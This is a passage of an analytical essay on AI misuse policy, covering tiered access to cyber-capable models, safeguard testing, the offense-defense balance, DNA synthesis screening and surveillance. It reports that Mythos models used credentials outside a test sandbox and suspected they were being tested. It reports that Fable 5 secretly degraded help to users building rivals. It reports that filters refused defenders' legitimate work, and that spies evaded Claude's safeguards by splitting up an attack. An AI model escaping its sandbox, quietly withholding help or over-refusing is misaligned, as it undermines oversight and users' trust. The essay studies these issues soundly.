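Other proposals would delay when anyone first reaches a dangerous capability. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard legal caps on the computing used to train and run AI, enforced by security features in the chips. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. But a fixed cap would become less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, regulators would have to lower a cap on training by about 65 per cent a year to keep that capability out of reach.

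In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slower AI progress. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment. Neither promise commits a company to slowing down alone.

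Whether a slowdown by the leaders alone would help depends on why the followers are behind. Suppose the leading company is 12 months from some dangerous capability and an open-weight developer is 16 months from it. If the leader halves its speed, it will need 24 months. If the open-weight developer makes its own discoveries, it will still release its model after 16 months, so the capability will spread just as soon, and defenders will lose the four months' warning they would have had from the leader's model. If it depends on distilling the leader's models, it will slow down too, and the capability will spread about a year later. The evidence on distillation suggests that real followers depend partly on the leaders' models.

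Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. But one company's decision to hold back a model it finds dangerous doesn't bind a competitor that is a few months behind. President Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A country that slows down alone risks losing its lead. That is a good objection to unilateral restraint, but a weaker one to an agreement that both the United States and China could verify. An agreement without China would do little to lengthen the lead time, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

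## Giving trusted users more than the public

Withholding a dangerous capability from everyone also keeps it from people who would use it to protect others. Tiered access is meant to avoid this by giving vetted users capabilities that the general public can't have. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their strongest cybersecurity models this way in 2026. Tiered access works only while the developer hosts the model, so it can't restrict who uses open-weight models.

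### From a request to an answer

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers keep AI systems on their own computers and let people use them remotely. The developer then has to limit what users can do with the system and stop them from removing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs in the cloud than when it runs on the user's hardware.

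*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies this idea to cybersecurity and argues for giving defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer can promote access to a capability, manage access to it, or deny access by default. The paper also divides defenders into types, including "keystone" defenders and critical organisations with immature security. These two need different help. A large software company can use a powerful model immediately, while a small hospital with no security staff may first need someone to build a product around the model.

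In a typical tiered system, a request goes through several stages:

1. The company checks who the user is and, for the higher tiers, what he wants the model for.
2. A filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, examines the request. It may block the request or pass it to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.
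3. The main model may refuse, because its developer has trained it to.
4. Another filter can examine the answer before the user sees it.
5. The company keeps a record, looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and can close the account.

A vetted user goes through the same stages, but with some filters switched off or with a model that refuses less.

Suppose identity checks turn away half of all attackers, the model refuses 80 per cent of the remaining harmful requests, filters stop 90 per cent of what is left, and monitoring closes the account in time in half of the remaining cases. One attacker in 200 then succeeds (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005). These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the stages fail independently. If every request that gets past the model also gets past the filters, the filters add nothing and one attacker in 20 succeeds. The spies who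 used Claude in 2025 exploited this kind of weakness when they split up their attack. Monitoring an account over several days is a better way to catch them than examining one request at a time.

### Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Access was "invitation-only", according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor.

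By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations that met its security requirements and whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce capability if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, but it favours big organisations almost by definition.

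In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic said that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Within ten days it had released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that Fable 5 has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of those filters, went only to selected organisations. Anthropic had been testing the filters for weeks, but the short interval is a reason for caution about its confidence in them.

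Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, with Mythos 5.1 reserved for vetted organisations. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says biologists can apply for the restricted version through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

Since October, security workers outside Project Glasswing have also been able to apply for Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

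| Tier | Who can apply | What they can do | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to attacks, analyse malware, find and confirm flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with teams that test security by attacking it | Carry out authorised break-ins, develop exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
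| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Test critical infrastructure, research the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals applying for the lowest tier show government ID and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as an accreditation or credit for finding a published software flaw, and must declare that it has controls including background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. No tier allows extortion, election interference or physical damage. The biology filters stay on after approval, so an attacker who gets through the cybersecurity checks gains only one kind of dangerous help.

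Many more people can benefit from a strong model if they never give it instructions directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that corporate customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The product returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but the customer can't tell the model to write an attack. This is probably the best form of tiered access for smaller organisations, because Anthropic can protect them without trusting them much. It still carries some risk, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker who managed to scan software that other people use.

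### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of OpenAI's equivalent. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained to find and exploit flaws. Individuals and organisations can apply for either. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is legitimate. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make an account harder to steal.

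OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the Blue version 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, 95.0 per cent. Removing the external filters therefore barely changed the completion rate, because the general model's training still made it refuse nearly all of these requests. The test did not measure the quality of the answers. In a separate test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber was slightly worse than the general model at finding and reporting flaws.

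OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to Daybreak customers first and planned a broad release afterwards, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialised cybersecurity model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Only Daybreak Red members can use it, according to Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* OpenAI had already used the model to find 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel and 81 new ones in the Firefox browser.

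OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that approved security partners can also use Blue or Red in their products and managed services. A firm that could not pass the checks for Red might therefore still benefit from it by hiring one of these partners.

### How well the safeguards work

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. But determined users sometimes get past safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal method. It aims to make such methods hard to discover and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

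Thousands of hours of testing is good evidence that casual misuse has become difficult. But it can't show how many attacks the safeguards have prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have tried. The public also has to rely largely on Anthropic's own summary of the results.

Filters also block harmless requests. iTnews reports that Anthropic estimated Fable 5's filters would interrupt fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admitted that some of the prompts they caught would be harmless. When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

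A developer in that position could remove many blocks without letting more attackers through. Anthropic says it has done something like this. In early testing, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the newer version's safeguards just as robust. The claim is plausible, but it would be more convincing if outside testers had confirmed that the two versions stop equally many malicious requests.

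False alarms from a model's safeguards can leave defenders without help when they most need it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after OpenAI's agents broke in, because Claude's safeguards had mistaken its investigators' work for an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that many other defenders have faced high refusal rates, which is one reason the companies created less restricted tiers.

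Safeguards also cost money. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competitors may drop them to save money. Five per cent is small compared with other cost differences, such as the one AISI found between GLM-5.2 and similar closed models.

The fear of losing customers may give developers a stronger reason to weaken safeguards. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable users for 30 days so that it can study attacks, and says this "carries real costs for us with customers". A security firm whose requests keep failing can also move to a rival. The developer with the loosest safeguards would gain these customers, while everyone would share the extra danger. A law requiring all developers to maintain comparable safeguards would remove most of that advantage, at least among companies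 that host their models in countries that enforce it.

### Who gets left out

In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Project Glasswing had only about 200 members even after expanding that month, or at most one for every thousand that Anthropic estimated would need those capabilities. According to Fernholz, OpenAI said in November that "thousands" of professionals were taking part in Daybreak.

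Those who were left out could fall behind in security. JPMorganChase could start looking for flaws in its systems with Mythos Preview in April, while a bank outside the programme had to use weaker models or wait for its software suppliers to release fixes. The excluded bank benefits when a member fixes software they both use, but it gets no such help with software it wrote itself.

Foreign users can easily lose access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. It believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but argued that the method it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping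 US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* quotes a complaint from John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, that "no one knows how these companies are picked". The group included no organisations abroad, although Anthropic had begun admitting more of them that same month. A foreign government or bank that relies on an American model for its defence has to consider that the US government could cut off its access within a day.

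Small firms and independent researchers can find it harder to qualify. A testing firm without accreditation or comparable proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers, among other requirements. Independent researchers can't get that tier at all. These rules keep out impostors, but they also protect established firms from new competitors. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude blocked most of his prompts. Anthropic told him to apply through Cursor, and someone on the forum replied that Cursor would offer the option to large corporate customers first.

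The companies reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, and OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure. This money should help organisations that can't afford the models, but it doesn't give excluded organisations any say in whether they get access.

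A developer can also use its control over access against competitors. iTnews reports that Fable 5 became less useful when it detected someone trying to build a rival frontier model, and didn't notify the user. There may be a safety argument for slowing such work, but the company making that argument would also benefit commercially. Secrecy makes this worse because users can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

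### Who should choose, and how to appeal

Altman supported extensive safety testing after the June order but objected to "the government picking the customers". In practice, the alternative is for companies like his to pick them. OpenAI reviews applications from would-be Daybreak partners and contacts those it considers a good fit. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

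Companies know their models best and see how people use them, but they may have to judge applications from competitors or critics. A government has intelligence about foreign spies and a better claim to act for the public, but it can use access to reward its supporters, punish its opponents or put pressure on other countries. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In the June order, the government gave no specific details of its concern.

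Dividing the job would be safer. A legislature or regulator could publish the criteria, the companies could apply them, and a body independent of both could hear appeals. Anthropic's detailed entry requirements show that a company can publish criteria without revealing much to attackers.

Appeals are less developed. Applicants Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Under *Identity verification on Claude*, people who repeatedly fail the photo check can also ask Anthropic's staff to investigate. These options help with mistakes about documents, but in both cases the company reviews its own decisions.

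In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher said that Anthropic had approved him instantly but OpenAI's programme kept rejecting him. A support worker replied that OpenAI's verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff couldn't tell him the reason. OpenAI later agreed to keep looking into the case privately. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, other users describe similar failures, including one who had previously been a member. Nobody has verified these accounts, and a software fault may explain them, but applicants who aren't given a reason can't tell whether they were refused or the software failed.

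Generous appeals would also help attackers. If a malicious applicant has a 10 per cent chance of approval each time and can apply every seven days, he has a 65 per cent chance of at least one approval in ten attempts, which would take about nine weeks. The company can prevent this by taking earlier refusals into account. He could also learn what to fake from detailed reasons for a refusal. An independent reviewer who sees the full file could correct an unfair decision without revealing sensitive evidence to the applicant.

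### When a vetted user is the attacker

Max Justicz, a technology executive who does security research as a hobby, told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in software he had examined before. Fernholz reports that within two hours the model found one that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it. Someone with worse intentions could have passed the same identity check and kept the flaw secret.

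More demanding checks would still miss some attackers. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any test of identity and profession. Identity checks may deter more attackers than they detect, just as the fear of being traced kept Aum Shinrikyo away from legitimate suppliers. This deterrent is weaker against someone who expects to die in the attack.

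The formula L = N × r × s gives an idea of how much insiders could matter. In the earlier example, safeguards that stopped nine attempts in ten reduced L to 0.01 successful attacks a year among a billion holders. Suppose a million holders now get unrestricted access, and that they succeed in half of their attempts because they are experts. The result depends on how often they try:

| How often vetted users attempt attacks, compared with the average holder | Successful attacks a year they add | Chance of at least one attack by anyone in ten years |
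|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 0.0005 | 10 per cent |
| Equally often | 0.005 | 14 per cent |
| Ten times as often | 0.05 | 45 per cent |

Without the vetted group, the ten-year chance is 9.5 per cent, so a million exceptions add little to the risk if the vetting is good. The last row shows what could happen if attackers sought out the programme and the checks failed to stop them. This is a real possibility because the programme offers what attackers want.

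Developers can limit what trusted users do after admitting them. Anthropic caps the number of people in its higher tiers and requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test beforehand. It also generally requires members to let it retain their data, but organisations that are already exempt can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic therefore has less data for investigating some of the people who have its most dangerous tools.

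An outsider can also get a trusted user's access by stealing their account. Engadget reports that US authorities were concerned in June that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. From 15 December 2026, even users in Anthropic's lowest tier must log in with methods that resist phishing and can no longer use long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy.

Finally, an honest user's AI agent may exceed its instructions. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated area the model was supposed to stay in. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion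 that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

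## Whether defences can be ready in time

Delaying releases and restricting access give defenders a few extra months before attackers have comparable systems. Musk hoped in 2015 that the many well-meaning people with these systems could then stop the few malicious users. That could work against attacks on software, but it is much less likely to work against an epidemic.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

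Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose an army can cover only half of its country's border. An invader will go through the other half, much as Germany avoided France's Maginot Line in 1940. If both countries doubled their forces, the defender could cover the whole border, leaving no gap for the invader.

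Software flaws follow a similar pattern. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers and defenders search independently for a fixed number of flaws, and defenders close every flaw they find. If there are 100 flaws, attackers find a share a, and defenders find and fix a share d, the number that attackers can still use is

100 × a × (1 − d)

| Share attackers find | Share defenders find and fix | Flaws attackers can still use |
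|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent | 5 |

The first three rows show that equal access to better tools helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones. Once defenders can find nearly all the flaws, attackers have few left to exploit. In the last row, defenders had the better tools first, which is what early-access programmes are meant to achieve.

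But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the repair. If they install only half of the repairs in the last row, attackers can use 27.5 flaws on the average computer instead of 5, which is worse than any row in the table.

Slow installation can remove the later stage that favours defenders. If both sides find the same share a of the flaws and users install a fraction f of the repairs, the formula becomes 100 × a × (1 − f × a). When f is half or less, this number keeps rising as the tools improve, and reaches at least 50 when both sides can find everything. The number of computers with the repairs installed is therefore more informative than the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's partners found in 2026.

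The model leaves out two factors that could matter a great deal. First, attackers and defenders who use similar AI systems will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Second, programmers, and the AI systems that now write much of their code, keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly benefit if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared, but they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

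More investment doesn't always favour defenders in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that if an attacker and a warship both kept adding missiles, the attacker would keep gaining, because some missiles always get through and the ship probably can't surround itself completely with interceptors. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

### When many defenders can help one another

Musk's argument is strongest when defenders share what they find. Suppose 22 defenders each find a random tenth of the flaws and pool their results. Together they find about 90 per cent, because the chance that all 22 miss a given flaw is 0.9^22, or about 10 per cent. An attacker working alone with the same tools could then use only about one in ten of the flaws he finds, compared with nine in ten against a single defender. Pooling would add much less if all 22 defenders used the same AI system and kept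 finding the same flaws, although the attacker's system might then also find flaws the defenders had already found.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. One argument for defence is that defenders outnumber attackers and can share discoveries freely, while attackers who share a new technique risk alerting their victims. Lohn also suggests that expert-level AI could let a small organisation protect itself about as well as a large company does today.

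However, an attacker chooses the target and needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to keep their systems running and can't change them carelessly. Lohn adds that a system is more resilient when people can take over manually. An organisation that replaces those people with AI may lose the manual controls that would have limited the damage from an attack.

Lohn concludes that whether AI will favour attack or defence in cyber conflict has no single answer, and he calls his assessments preliminary. Amodei sees at least some hope that cyber defence can keep up if people invest in it. Equal access could help under either view, but neither justifies confidence that it will make everyone safe.

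### Why an epidemic is harder to stop

One person's personal AGI can't immunise a city in the way that one programmer's repair can protect millions of computers. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Amodei thinks that unless the response is extremely fast, much of the harm will happen before it takes effect. He therefore expects only limited protection from biological defence and relies mainly on prevention, at least until the technology improves.

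A delay in detecting an outbreak can greatly increase the number of people infected. Suppose infections double every week and health officials notice the outbreak when 1,000 people have caught the disease. If nothing slows the spread, about 20 million will have caught it 100 days later. If officials had noticed three weeks earlier, at 125 infections, the total 100 days after detection would be about 2.5 million.

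AI could speed up some parts of the response much more than others. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, by which time countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. An AI system that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days, because most of the time went on testing and manufacturing. Health services then had to vaccinate people.

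Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also fits this problem poorly because both sides make all their investments in a single round, so it leaves out timing. In an epidemic, the same vaccine could save millions of people if it arrived in March but very few if it arrived in December.

### Detection, protective equipment, clean air and vaccines

Some defences can slow an epidemic before anyone has a vaccine. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, blocking 40 per cent of transmission reduces that to 1.5, and the epidemic grows more slowly. Blocking 60 per cent reduces it to 1, and the epidemic stops growing. So biological defence can also reach a point where it works much better, but only if enough people are protected in time.

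Respirators are the simplest example. In tests, an N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of particles, and its filtering doesn't depend on which pathogen they carry. It has to fit properly, and people need to have one before demand surges, as it did in early 2020, when many hospitals ran short.

Air disinfection requires less effort from the people it protects. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills microbes but penetrates skin and eyes much less than ordinary germicidal light. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) reports that the lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. This is good evidence that they clean the air, but a test with bacteria in a chamber can't show how many infections they would prevent in a school or an office. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms need adequate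 ventilation.

To detect outbreaks early, laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travellers, which could reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. But the three weeks gained in the earlier example would help little if officials spent them debating whether the signal was real.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Amodei names mRNA vaccines as an early example of a defence that people can adapt to a particular virus. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

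### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse to supply material for a dangerous virus. Amodei wants governments to make this screening compulsory. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) shows that the suppliers did nothing illegal. Edison and colleagues ordered fragments that were legal and individually harmless, and received enough of them to encode the virus. The supposed customer had no laboratory and no publications in molecular biology, but only one of the 36 suppliers asked for proof of authorisation, and that request was about a toxin, not the virus. The test covered screening practices in October 2023, according to an article carried by the University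 of Nebraska Medical Center, so it may not describe what suppliers do now.

The study also can't show how many suppliers failed to recognise the sequences. Several careful firms told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised them but shipped the fragments because they were legal. The firms said customers would go elsewhere if such orders were delayed. Someone who received the fragments would still need considerable skill to produce an infectious virus from them, and many people today have some immunity from related strains, which makes a pandemic less likely. Edison and colleagues still think the danger is serious, since even a 10 per cent chance of a new pandemic would mean several million expected deaths.

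Legal requirements seem to change what suppliers do. After a French rule on DNA fragments became better known in 2024, Edison and colleagues saw a marked increase in screening among suppliers that served French researchers. Those suppliers had previously turned down even free screening tools.

The United States has moved more slowly. Its 2024 framework covered buyers who received federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal agency responsible for health emergencies, says that an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

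The new policy is considerably stricter:

- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has checked.
- Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised.
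- Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

These requirements won't apply in full until October 2027. A capability that first appears now could reach open-weight models before then. The policy also doesn't apply to private laboratories and individuals who receive no federal money, so it is unlikely to cover a terrorist.

Congress could close this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter in June that called for such a law. But in November NTI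 was still urging Congress to act.

Edison and colleagues didn't test Chinese firms, which they say have an estimated 40 per cent of the world market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. This requirement might persuade large exporters to screen, but it would have little effect on suppliers with no American customers.

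In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out a funder's targets for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would catch it 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen.

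AI may also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing orders with known pathogens will become less reliable as AI designs sequences unlike anything in nature. Edison and colleagues think viruses will be difficult to redesign this way, because they often stop working if too much of their genetic sequence changes. Screening is therefore likely to remain useful for some time, but regulators will have to keep testing and updating it.

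### Who should pay for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls this approach "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. It includes better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. Buterin prefers these defences to central control because they can protect people without giving anyone power over everyone else. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and helped its people govern themselves.

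In the software example, Buterin's approach would mean raising d before a rises. This is harder when the same tool helps both attackers and defenders, as an AI system that finds software flaws does. Air filters and respirators suit the approach better because they do almost nothing for an attacker.

OpenAI's idea of AI resilience overlaps with Buterin's. Altman and Pachocki draw a comparison with cars that covers roads as well as seat belts. Drivers paid for seat belts when they bought their cars, but taxpayers paid for most of the roads. Altman and Pachocki don't say who should pay for the equivalent in AI.

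Individuals have little reason to pay for these defences themselves. Suppose the world faced a 0.3 per cent chance each year of an epidemic that would kill 2 million people, and a defence programme halved that chance. The programme would save an average of 3,000 lives a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, it would be worth $30 billion a year to the world, but less than $4 to each of its 8 billion people. If the epidemic would kill only 100,000, the programme would be worth $1.5 billion a year in total, or about 19 cents a person. An airport would also have little reason to pay for disinfecting lamps, since much of the benefit would go to people who never passed through it.

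Businesses that act responsibly can lose money. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes that screening orders is costly, delays some of them and occasionally means turning down a sale, while a firm that skips screening may win the order. A law requiring every supplier to screen would reduce this disadvantage, because suppliers could pass the cost on to customers without losing them to a less careful rival.

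AI companies could contribute more money to defences, since their products may increase the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic already subsidise some cyber defence, but they decide how much to give and to whom. A compulsory levy would be more dependable but hard to collect from foreign developers of open-weight models. Taxpayers also have good reason to fund clean air and faster vaccines, which would reduce deaths from natural diseases even if nobody ever used AI in a biological attack.

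### What preventive policing would have to achieve

There may be no adequate defence against some weapons once someone has built them. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons. He believes that if a discovery suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with materials anyone could get, civilisation would need to stop them before they acted.

He calls this preventive policing. It would require surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for any person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. In his example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and alerts human officers to anything suspicious.

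Defences might have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year worldwide, and each would succeed unless the authorities stopped it. Stopping 99 per cent would still leave a 63 per cent chance of at least one successful attack in ten years. To reduce that chance to about 1 per cent, the authorities would have to stop 99.99 per cent. If a system monitoring the world's 8 billion people wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, that would be about 80,000 innocent people a day.

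Even an accurate system would destroy most people's privacy. It would record conversations with doctors, lawyers and partners, and people might stop saying things they wouldn't want an official to hear. Journalists could no longer promise to protect their sources.

A worldwide surveillance system could also make tyranny much harder to resist. If it can detect two people planning a massacre, it can also detect two people planning a strike. A ruler who took it over could use it against anyone who tried to remove him.

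Bostrom thinks even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional destruction on a regional scale. But it would be hard to show that it was necessary. In some of his scenarios, the surveillance system would have to exist before anyone invented the weapon it was meant to guard against, so people would have to give up their privacy while the danger was still hypothetical. He doesn't claim to have settled whether they should, and says his paper leaves out other important considerations.

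### Monitoring materials and equipment

Governments can instead monitor the few things an attacker is likely to need. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, licences for amateur genetic engineers, and limits on access to certain advanced instruments. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. The new American policy is less restrictive, because laboratories can keep their machines if approved software authorises each job.

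Edison and colleagues propose a registration system for the most sensitive DNA. Researchers would enter the sequences they need, describe their project and receive an electronic certificate to send with their order. Suppliers could check the certificate immediately, and a tracking system designed to protect customers' privacy would detect suspicious combinations of orders across companies and countries. The scheme would reveal some information about scientists' work, but not their conversations at home or anything about people who never buy DNA.

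This kind of monitoring protects people far more than watching everyone would, for the same loss of privacy, as long as attackers depend on something scarce. It would fail against a weapon made from everyday materials, like Bostrom's imaginary bomb. The biological attacks that people fear most today still require specialised materials and equipment, so the narrower approach is the better one to try first. It offers little protection against cyberattacks, which need no such materials.

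## Checks on those who hold the strongest systems

Vetting customers and screening DNA orders restrain the public but do little to restrain the people who run AI companies or governments, who will have the strongest systems. A company can let its own staff use a model it considers too dangerous to sell, and a government can build one in secret.

### Limits inside the company

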